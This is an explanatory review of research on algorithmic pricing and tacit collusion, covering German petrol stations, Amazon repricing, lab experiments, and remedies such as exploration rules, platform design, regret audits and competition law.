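Germany keeps a public record of petrol prices that shows changes within a day. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used it to study pricing software that became widely available there in 2017. They didn't know which stations had adopted the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather.

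Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the procedure in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. For each station, the team found the week with the clearest break in each measure. They counted the station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other, which was true of about 20 percent of stations. Most breaks came in the summer of 2017, when the software was reaching the market, whereas chance coincidences would have been spread more evenly over time.

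Stations may also adopt software because their margins are already changing. To address this, Assad and colleagues used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a sign that its headquarters supported it. A decision at headquarters is less likely to depend on conditions at one station.

On average, adoption raised margins by about 15 percent, but the effect depended on the competition:

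| Local market | Effect on margins |
|---|---|
| One station | No increase |
| Two or three stations, some of which adopt | No increase |
| Two or three stations, all of which adopt | Almost 40 percent above markets where none adopt |

The margin is only the part of the price above cost. If a station makes 10 cents on a litre that sells for 1.50 euros, a 40 percent increase in its margin adds 4 cents to the price.

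Better estimates of demand do not easily explain this pattern. Software that predicts customers' behaviour more accurately should also help stations without competitors, but their margins did not rise. If the software mainly learned how readily customers switch between stations, it would help only stations with competitors. But it should then also have helped stations that adopted it when their competitors did not, and those stations did not gain.

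A Swedish study found no such increase. *Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) uses data on which algorithm each station was using at each time between 2021 and 2023. Only a handful of stations used AI. They changed their prices much more often after adopting it, and their margins were somewhat lower on average, although they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak in demand. The Swedish Competition Authority (2024) described AI fuel pricing as still experimental. The two countries' results may be compatible, because so few Swedish stations used AI that there can hardly have been many markets where every station did.

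### Price rises on Amazon

Many sellers on Amazon let a repricing company change their prices automatically. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, by Musolff, uses data from one such company. Sellers that started using automatic repricing cut their prices by 17 percent, and market prices fell by about 10 percent. Amazon lists all offers for a product on one page and usually displays one of the cheapest most prominently, so a seller gains a lot by charging slightly less than the others.

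The simplest repricing tools undercut the cheapest competitor until the price reaches a minimum set by the seller. Two sellers using such a tool would soon drive the price down to their minimums. Repricing companies therefore also offer a "resetting" strategy, which raises the price again in the hope that competitors will follow. When a seller adopted it in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose by 11.4 percent. The resulting cycles of undercutting and resetting were still rare in Musolff's data.

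Musolff illustrates the equilibrium with two sellers that have no costs and take turns changing their prices. Prices are whole numbers, and the cheaper seller sells 20 units minus its price. The monopoly price is therefore 10. One seller always undercuts by 1. The other does the same until its next price would be 4 or less, and then raises its price to 16. The first seller follows with 15, and the undercutting starts again. Over a full cycle, the lower of the two prices averages 9.6, and the sellers together earn 89 percent of monopoly profit. If both sellers always undercut, or if both used the resetting strategy, they would end up pricing at cost.

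The jump to 16 is a fixed rule rather than exploration. The seller does briefly give up sales by charging more than its rival, as an exploring seller might, but the tool makes the same jump whatever happened after the last one and keeps no estimate that the result could change. The jump works somewhat like a signal to the rival to raise its price, though the rival doesn't need to understand it. A program that always charges 1 less than its competitor will go up to 15 automatically.

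The people who choose the pricing rules may well explore. A merchant who turns on resetting to see whether it pays is experimenting, and so is a repricing company that tries a new strategy. Many sellers reset at around 4 in the morning, when they have few sales to lose. A seller who wanted to limit the losses from an experiment would choose the same hour, so the timing doesn't show whether sellers are experimenting or just following a resetting rule.

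Fixed pricing rules, which involve no learning, can also raise prices by accident. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2021) describes a case in which one bookseller on Amazon set its price at 0.9983 times a rival's, while the rival charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price. Each round of changes raised both prices by about 27 percent, and the book eventually cost nearly 24 million dollars.

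### When one seller reprices faster

Brown and MacKay mainly study the speed of repricing. They collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from five large online retailers. Two could change their prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly, early on Sunday morning. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10 percent more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers about 30 percent more.

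A model without any learning can explain this. In the market that Hansen and colleagues simulated, production costs nothing and each seller's sales are 0.48 − 0.9 × own price + 0.6 × rival's price. If both sellers set prices at the same time, each charges 0.40 and earns 0.144.

Now suppose one seller can change its price only once a week, while the other responds almost immediately. If the slow seller charges p, the fast seller's most profitable price is 0.267 + p/3. The slow seller knows that a price cut will bring its rival's price down too, so it has less to gain from cutting. Given this response, its profit is p(0.64 − 0.7p), which is highest at a price of about 0.46. The fast seller then charges 0.42. Both prices are above 0.40, and both sellers earn more than before, with a profit of 0.146 for the slow one and 0.158 for the fast one.

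Neither seller experiments or punishes the other. When Brown and MacKay fitted a model of this kind to the five retailers, it implied that differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5 percent and profits by 10 percent.

Brown and MacKay also show that prices can rise when all sellers are equally fast, if each commits to a formula that depends on the others' prices. Even simple linear formulas can support the monopoly price. They therefore think the German result could reflect either collusion or this kind of commitment.

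### Markets with people and algorithms

It is hard to know from field data what prices would have been without algorithms. Werner's *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* addresses this with a laboratory experiment in which people and Q-learners set prices in the same market. Two or three sellers offer an identical product that costs nothing to make and choose whole-number prices from 0 to 5. Sixty simulated customers each buy one unit from the cheapest seller if the price is no higher than 4. The monopoly price is therefore 4, and Werner uses the equilibrium at 1 as the competitive benchmark.

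The experiment had 313 participants, some of whom only received an algorithm's profits. Each group played three games of 25, 17 and 11 rounds. The algorithms had learned by playing one another in simulations and did not learn or explore during the experiment. The table shows average market prices over all three games, except for markets with only algorithms, where it shows average prices after training.

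| Sellers | Average price |
|---|---|
| Two people | 2.48 |
| One person, one algorithm | 2.61 |
| Two algorithms | 3.97 |
| Three people | 1.86 |
| Two people, one algorithm | 1.32 |
| One person, two algorithms | 2.48 |
| Three algorithms | 2.26 |

In markets with two sellers, replacing one person with an algorithm did not significantly change the price, but replacing both raised it almost to the monopoly level. This resembles the German finding for markets where all stations adopted algorithms. In markets with three sellers, a single algorithm seems to have lowered prices, though the difference was only marginally significant. People also improved with practice, and by the third game groups of three people charged 2.40 on average, about as much as three algorithms.

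The algorithm that played against people used a version of win-stay, lose-shift. It charged 4 if everyone had charged 4 or everyone had charged 1 in the previous round, and 1 otherwise. Some people learned to exploit this by charging 3 whenever the algorithm returned to 4, and then 1 in the next round.

Against one algorithm, this strategy earns 180 and 30 in alternate rounds, averaging 105 per round, less than the 120 from always charging 4. Against two algorithms, it averages 100, while always charging 4 earns 80. Yet Werner estimates that 29 percent of people exploited the algorithms in both cases. When two people faced one algorithm, they needed to coordinate with each other to raise the price, and most failed.

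The experiment also shows how exploration can shape prices in a market where no seller is exploring. Werner chose the algorithms from 10 million simulations for each market size, looking for ones that earned high profits and were hard to exploit. For markets with two sellers, the chosen algorithm came from the setting in which exploration faded most slowly, with the exploration rate taking about 460 million periods to fall to 1 percent. Someone who saw only the prices the algorithm charged people would find no sign of that exploration.

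The results may not apply to algorithms chosen less carefully. The 100 best algorithms for two sellers all learned win-stay, lose-shift, compared with about a third across all settings.

### What could explain the German margins?

Learned collusion fits the German result well. It requires at least two algorithms, so it would explain why a station gained nothing by adopting one alone. Where all stations had adopted algorithms, they also became more likely to respond immediately to a competitor's price cut, but no more likely to respond to an increase. Clark and Ershov compare this to punishment or price matching.

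But fixed rules could produce the same response. Rule-based software is common at Swedish petrol stations, and in Friberg's data on markets with two stations, algorithms appear to follow price cuts faster than people do. In Brown and MacKay's model, the seller that reprices quickly also follows price cuts, although it has no interest in punishing anyone.

Competing stations might also have used the same software, since many German stations adopted the product of one developer, a2i Systems (Harrington, 2024). A shared program could combine the stations' data or coordinate their prices. Even if it kept their data separate, two copies might test prices in step and so keep prices high, as Hansen and colleagues' sellers did. Assad and colleagues could not see which software each station used, so they could not compare competitors that shared a program with those that did not.

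It isn't clear whether the German petrol-pricing software experiments with prices. Clark and Ershov say that developers reveal little about their algorithms, but that many probably use reinforcement learning. According to Werner, the neural networks known to set petrol prices learn from existing data rather than from their own trials. Learning from scratch, as Calvano and colleagues' sellers did, would take at least 45 years if the software set one price an hour, so any learned collusion probably began with historical data or simulations.

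The German data are therefore evidence against better demand estimates as the main explanation, but they don't show which of the other three is right. On Amazon, we know more about the tools, and fixed rules are clearly the better explanation. Elsewhere, sellers use both learning tools and fixed rules. Werner cites a survey in which 27 percent of third-party pricing tools were described as self-learning, while 44 percent of providers used simpler methods such as fixed rules.

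### Why prices alone cannot reveal exploration

Suppose two petrol stations both charge 1.80 euros. One day station A charges 1.74, the next day station B does too, and then both return to 1.80. A's algorithm may have tried 1.74 at random, and B's may have learned to punish price cuts. But both stations may also be following fixed rules, using a program that moves their prices together, or reacting to a brief fall in wholesale prices. Whether A was exploring depends on which price its algorithm rated highest that day, which the price record doesn't show.

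The record is even less helpful if neither station ever cuts its price, because we would need to know what happens after a cut to tell genuine collusion from spurious collusion. More years of data from the same two stations would not help if their behaviour stayed the same.

An algorithm often explores less as it learns, so in a single group of sellers we can't separate the effect of less exploration from the effect of more experience. To separate them, we would need data from many similar markets in which the amount of exploration differed for reasons unrelated to demand or competition.

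Where field data are lacking, researchers sometimes use simulations based on real markets. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, Zhao and Berman fit their model to a large Amazon dataset and then let learning algorithms compete in it. This makes the customers more realistic, but the researchers still choose how the algorithms explore. Zhao also infers the use of algorithms on Amazon from how closely actual prices move together, but this does not show whether the algorithms learn.

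The most useful data would come from the pricing software's records. For each price change, these could show how the algorithm rated the available prices, whether it picked one at random, and how much the chosen price earned. Researchers would also need to know which program each competitor used and whether the programs shared data. They could then check whether a seller had ever tested a price cut while its rivals kept their prices high, and whether its algorithm had estimated the result correctly.

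Accidents can provide some of the same evidence. The repricing company in Musolff's study sometimes had too many price changes to process, so some planned resets didn't happen. Musolff could therefore compare the same offers on days with and without a reset. When a reset went through, the seller's own price was 7.7 percent higher and its competitors' prices were 1.2 percent higher on average. Similarly, if a fault made a petrol station post too low a price, researchers could see how rivals respond to a price cut without having to guess the reason for it.

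## Which changes to exploration reduce collusion, and what do they cost?

If sellers keep prices high because they have stopped testing price cuts, one remedy is to make them test more. Regulators and platforms could also give algorithms better information, separate algorithms that learned together, reward price cuts, or check sellers' records for profitable changes they missed. Most evidence on these remedies comes from simulations.

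### Exploring more, or for longer

In *Collusion by mistake*, Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) varied exploration in a simulated market where firms choose how much to produce. The firms were Q-learners that remembered the last period's price, and their exploration rate fell to a final value of 0.1, 1 or 10 percent. Firms cooperated less when they explored more.

Abada and colleagues also analysed two Q-learners without memory in a prisoner's dilemma. If exploration fades too fast, the agents can get stuck with higher value estimates for cooperation than for defection. If exploration stays constant, they don't learn to cooperate. That second result must depend on the analysis's simplifying assumptions, because in Banchio and Mantegazza's equations, cooperation can last at any constant exploration rate below a threshold.

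A legal minimum exploration rate would be hard to set because the threshold varies so much. In the money game it ranged from 0.18 to 0.67, depending on the payoffs, while in Hansen and colleagues' market a rate of 0.01 was enough to bring prices close to the Nash level. A regulator would need to know both the payoffs and the learning rule to choose a rate that works.

Longer exploration can also increase collusion if it eventually stops. In den Boer and colleagues' two-price market, when exploration faded more slowly, more pairs of sellers had time to learn to punish price cuts. Sellers that have learned this have a good reason not to undercut, so a few more trials would not lead them to start.

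The trials need not cost much. In the market that Hansen and colleagues simulated, a seller earns 0.144 per period when both sellers charge the Nash price of 0.40. If it instead picks a price at random between 0 and 0.80, it earns 0.096 on average. An exploration rate of 0.01 would therefore cost it about 0.3 percent of its profit, and a rate of 0.1 about 3 percent. Sellers that had been charging the monopoly price have a much stronger reason to resist such a rule than the cost of the trials, because the return of competition would cut their profit by a quarter.

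### Intervening while algorithms learn

A regulator could also take part in the market and try to teach the algorithms to compete. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, tested this in a simulated electricity market where a few firms each used a fleet of batteries to buy and sell power. The firms' algorithms saw only past prices and their own payoffs, but quickly learned to act as if they were colluding. Abada and Lambin show that poor exploration could explain this behavior.

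In *Algorithms in Power Markets*, an early account of the work, Abada and Lambin describe adding a regulator, a player whose goal was to raise the welfare of everyone in the market or to reduce excess profits. Adding this player made no significant difference. *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (Brero, Lepore and colleagues, 2022) reports that in a 2020 version of the study, welfare was lower with the regulator than under collusion.

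Two other approaches worked better. In the first, a regulator such as the grid operator traded in the market while the algorithms were still learning. This timing makes sense because algorithms that have stopped exploring are unlikely to discover that the regulator would make competition profitable. In the second, each small battery owner had a separate algorithm, instead of one firm running a whole fleet.

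Abada and Lambin acknowledge that both approaches may be hard to put in place. A regulator would have to know when firms were training their algorithms, and might have to intervene again whenever firms retrained them. Controlling each battery separately would mean giving up central management of the fleet. The trade news site RenewEconomy reports a related suggestion from Australia's energy market commission, that home batteries could disrupt collusion by supplying power when prices spike.

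### Revealing the winning bid

Some markets can make algorithms more competitive without additional random trials. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) simulated two Q-learners bidding for an item worth 1 to each. The learners could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 and had no memory of past auctions. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the other bidder's bid in a second-price auction.

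After a million auctions, the bidders paid the competitive price of 0.95 on average under the second-price rule. Under the first-price rule they paid only 0.24, although competition should have pushed both bids to at least 0.90. Here the bidders gain from collusion at the auctioneer's expense.

Banchio and Skrzypacz also ran 100 million auctions with a constant exploration rate of 0.001. The first-price bidders still bid low most of the time, so fading exploration was not the cause of the low bids.

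The bidders keep returning to low bids through spontaneous coupling. Suppose both bid 0.30, so each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average. If one tries 0.40, it wins every time and earns 0.60. The other then follows, but each now earns only 0.30 on average, and both drift back to the lower bid.

This changes if the auctioneer reveals the winning bid. Each bidder can then calculate what every possible bid would have earned and use synchronous updating. If the other bidder offered 0.40, a bid of 0.30 would have earned nothing and a bid of 0.45 would have earned 0.55. With this information, bids rose close to the competitive level. Google began telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won in 2019, when it switched its display advertising auctions to a first-price format.

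The remedy is easy for the auctioneer to adopt, but it works only if the bidding programs use the information. If the programs remember past auctions, the information might even help them collude, since they could use it to detect and punish a bidder that breaks an understanding to bid low. Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders had no memory, so their experiment could not test this.

Collusion also depends on the bidders' algorithms. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) found that the low bids depended on the bidders' starting estimates, and that bids were much higher when a Q-learner faced Exp3, the bandit algorithm that den Boer and colleagues tested. However, Rawat's *Algorithmic Collusion in Auctions* (2023) used randomised simulations and found lower revenue in first-price auctions, both when bidders valued the item equally and when their values were only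 related.

Feedback is harder to provide when sellers offer different products, because a seller can't work out from one competing price how much it would have sold at each of its own possible prices. A platform could estimate those amounts from its sales data, though the estimates might be wrong.

Stopping collusion among bidders can also harm consumers. Zhao and Berman find that sellers' algorithms can learn to bid less for advertising, which lowers the cost of making a sale. If enough consumers find it hard to search for alternatives, product prices can then fall below the competitive level. Restoring competition in the advertising auction could raise those prices again.

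### Separating algorithms that learned together

Giving trained Q-learners new partners breaks up their collusion, but they soon rebuild most of it if they can keep learning. Separating them only once would therefore reduce collusion only temporarily.

A regulator can't give a petrol station new competitors, but it could require firms to retrain their algorithms from time to time without their rivals' algorithms present. Each firm would have to pay for the retraining and might lose some of what its algorithm had learned about customers. RenewEconomy reports that retraining was considered impractical for Australia's battery-trading algorithms. Restricting automatic bidding was also difficult, because the energy market commission said such bidding helps to manage very complex systems and contributes to lower prices.

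### Rewarding price cuts

An online platform can raise the reward for a price cut by showing the seller to more customers. A seller that happens to try a lower price then earns more from it, so its algorithm should need fewer trials to learn that undercutting pays.

*Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) shows that such rules can, in theory, greatly benefit customers even if sellers are infinitely patient and want to collude. In simulations with Q-learners, however, these gains sometimes required rules that depended on past behaviour and treated sellers differently.

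Sellers could get around a rule without memory by taking turns. Suppose a platform displays only the cheaper of two sellers. Seller A charges 1.89 and seller B charges 1.93, and they swap prices every period. Each serves all the customers every other period, at close to the monopoly price. The platform could prevent this by continuing to display A until B's price was, say, 10 percent lower. Johnson and colleagues found that their more sophisticated rules led to low prices by disrupting this kind of rotation.

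Evidence from Amazon also suggests that rewarding low prices is not always enough to keep prices down. Resetting strategies raised prices there even though the site favours cheap offers.

Brero and colleagues object that the rules of Johnson and colleagues limit customers to one seller. They propose displaying every seller whose price is below a threshold. They prove that if the threshold is just above cost, the only equilibrium has all sellers charging close to cost, and customers can still choose among them. But the platform has to set the threshold correctly. If the threshold is 1.05 and costs rise from 1 to 1.10, no seller can be displayed without pricing below cost.

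Brero and colleagues therefore trained a second learning algorithm to set the threshold in response to sellers' prices. They rewarded it for the benefit to customers after the sellers adapted to its rule. The learned rule did better than Johnson and colleagues' rules and kept working when sellers' costs changed. These results come from simulated Q-learners, so they don't show how well a learned rule would work against people trying to outwit it. *Stackelberg POMDP* (2022), which studies a similar rule, notes that hiding expensive sellers reduces the variety available to customers.

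### Auditing sellers for missed profits

An auditor could check whether a seller missed profitable price changes, rather than regulate how it explores. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a test based on regret, which is the extra profit a seller would have made by changing its prices if its rivals' prices and market conditions had stayed the same.

When both sellers in the bare Bertrand market charge 2, each earns 0.50 but could have earned 0.90 by charging 1.90, so its regret is at least 0.40 per period. When both charge 1.07, neither could have earned more at any other available price, so regret is zero.

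The audit uses calibrated regret, the measure that no-swap-regret algorithms keep low. It is the average profit a seller missed by not following the best rule σ for replacing its prices, such as "charge 1.90 whenever the actual price was 2":

regret = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)]

Here T is the number of periods, pₜ is the price charged in period t, and uₜ(p) is the profit that price p would have earned in that period.

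Ordinary no-regret algorithms meet a weaker test, which considers only the best single price. Hartline and colleagues give an example of what this can miss. A seller with a cost of 0.10 can tell which buyers place a low value on both its own product and its rival's. It charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. The equilibrium prices without such information would be about 0.50 and 0.55. Their assumptions about buyers imply these profits:

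| Prices | Seller's profit per buyer |
|---|---|
| 0.30 for low-value buyers, 0.66 for others | 0.178 |
| The best single price for everyone, 0.52 | 0.177 |
| 0.30 for low-value buyers, 0.60 for others | 0.191 |

No single price would have earned the seller more than the prices it charged, so it would pass the weaker test. But charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66 would have raised its profit by 0.013 per buyer, so it has positive calibrated regret.

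Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, give a second reason for using the stricter test. They construct a market in which one seller manipulates a learning rival into charging high prices, though neither has private information. Both sellers earn more than they would under competition, yet both would pass the weaker test in the long run.

### How the audit depends on exploration

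An auditor can see how much a seller sold at the price it charged, but not how much it would have sold at other prices. The 2024 version of the audit therefore requires the algorithm to give every price some chance and to record those chances. If an algorithm had a 1 percent chance of charging 1.90 and made a sale when it did, the auditor counts that sale 100 times to make up for the periods when the algorithm could have charged 1.90 but didn't.

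The audit makes sellers keep testing price cuts without requiring a particular learning method. Hartline and colleagues prove that any algorithm with low regret can collect the necessary data with little loss of performance. But estimates based on rare trials are noisy, so a seller that explores less has to provide more data.

The 2025 version no longer requires sellers to try every price, since a seller may have good reasons to avoid some, such as preferring 2.99 to 3.00. For untried prices, the auditor assumes the highest regret consistent with the data. A seller therefore can't pass the audit just by never testing a price cut that would have proved profitable.

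### Which high prices it catches

The audit can catch both spurious and genuine collusion. It holds the rival's prices fixed when calculating regret, so it ignores any punishment that a price cut would have triggered. A seller that doesn't undercut because it has learned that doing so starts a price war has the same regret as one that has never tested the cut, so the auditor doesn't have to settle the dispute over which of these explains Q-learners' behaviour.

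The audit would also identify the right seller in the market that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues studied. The learner there has almost no regret, so it would pass. The seller that draws its prices from a fixed distribution would fail, because it earns about 0.37 per period but could have earned almost 1 by always charging slightly less than the learner.

Sellers charging high prices can still pass the audit if the auditor does not know their costs. Suppose two sellers with a cost of 1 both charge 2, and the next lower price is 1.90. If their cost were 1.80, each would earn 0.10 per period whether it charged 2 or undercut to 1.90, so neither would have a reason to undercut. They would therefore pass if the auditor accepted 1.80 as a possible cost. In the 2025 study's simulations, Q-learners with high prices failed when the auditor knew their costs fairly precisely, but could pass when the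 range of possible costs was too wide. Hartline and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators investigate which costs are reasonable in each market.

A seller can also pass the audit by ignoring information that would have led it to charge less. Some high prices also involve little regret. In the example based on Brown and MacKay's model, where one seller reprices faster than the other, the slower seller could have raised its profit by only about 2 percent by changing its price while its rival's stayed the same. Whether it passed would depend on how much regret the auditor tolerated.

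The audit can also fail sellers that have not harmed customers. A seller that mistakenly charges too little has regret because it would have earned more at a higher price. Hartline and colleagues accept that a seller with high regret may not be colluding, but they argue that regulators can still require low regret because good algorithms that achieve it already exist.

### Where exploration rules don't fit

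Firms may not choose the exploration rate that is best for customers. Conjeaud finds that Q-learners still collude when firms choose their own rates, and concludes that regulators should control the technology itself. Abada and colleagues are more optimistic. In their simulations, a neural-network method consistently earned more than Q-learning, so managers who are free to choose could end up with algorithms that compete. They suggest that choosing an overly simple algorithm might be a sign of collusion. Conjeaud's players could choose only among Q-learners, which may explain the different conclusions.

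A minimum exploration rate would also be meaningless for a system with no exploration setting, such as a language model or a fixed repricing rule. A separate program could replace one price in a hundred with a random one, but the system might learn nothing from the results, or might learn the wrong lesson. Tran and Yu's language models, for example, learned from forced trials to start price wars.

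The regret audit applies more widely because it uses prices and sales rather than an algorithm's settings. But a language model that always charges the same price would produce little evidence about other prices, so it might fail the 2025 version even if its price is competitive, unless its owner makes it experiment.

Finally, requiring all learning agents to explore could reduce cooperation that nobody wants to prevent. Barfuss and Meylahn found that their agents cooperated more when they explored little, and they note that their findings matter for both encouraging cooperation and preventing collusion. A minimum exploration rate should therefore apply only to competing sellers.

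### What the law covers

Competition law mostly targets agreements. In the United States, courts now generally require evidence of an agreement under the Sherman Act, the main federal law against price-fixing. In 1993 the Supreme Court described tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an agreement, as "not in itself unlawful". Hartline and colleagues explain that courts have trouble telling tacit collusion apart from independent decisions, and that it is hard to order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react.

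Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits anticompetitive agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly coordinate without a formal agreement. Firms may still adapt independently to what their competitors do. Den Boer and colleagues note that people have proposed various changes to the law because learned collusion might escape the existing ban on cartels.

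California's AB 325, which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers pricing methods that two or more parties use and that rely on competitors' data. The law prohibits using or distributing such a method as part of an illegal agreement, or coercing others to adopt the prices the method recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to bring. It does not ban algorithms from learning on their own to charge high prices.

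In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords, alleging that landlords used the software to share confidential data and align their rents. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would bar the software from using competitors' current private data to set rents, and would require any private data used to train its models to be at least a year old.

Neither measure targets two firms that run separate learning algorithms and share no private data. If the firms have no agreement, US and EU cartel rules don't clearly apply to them, even if their algorithms have learned to punish price cuts. A regret audit could detect the high prices, but lawmakers or courts would first have to make failing the audit an offence.
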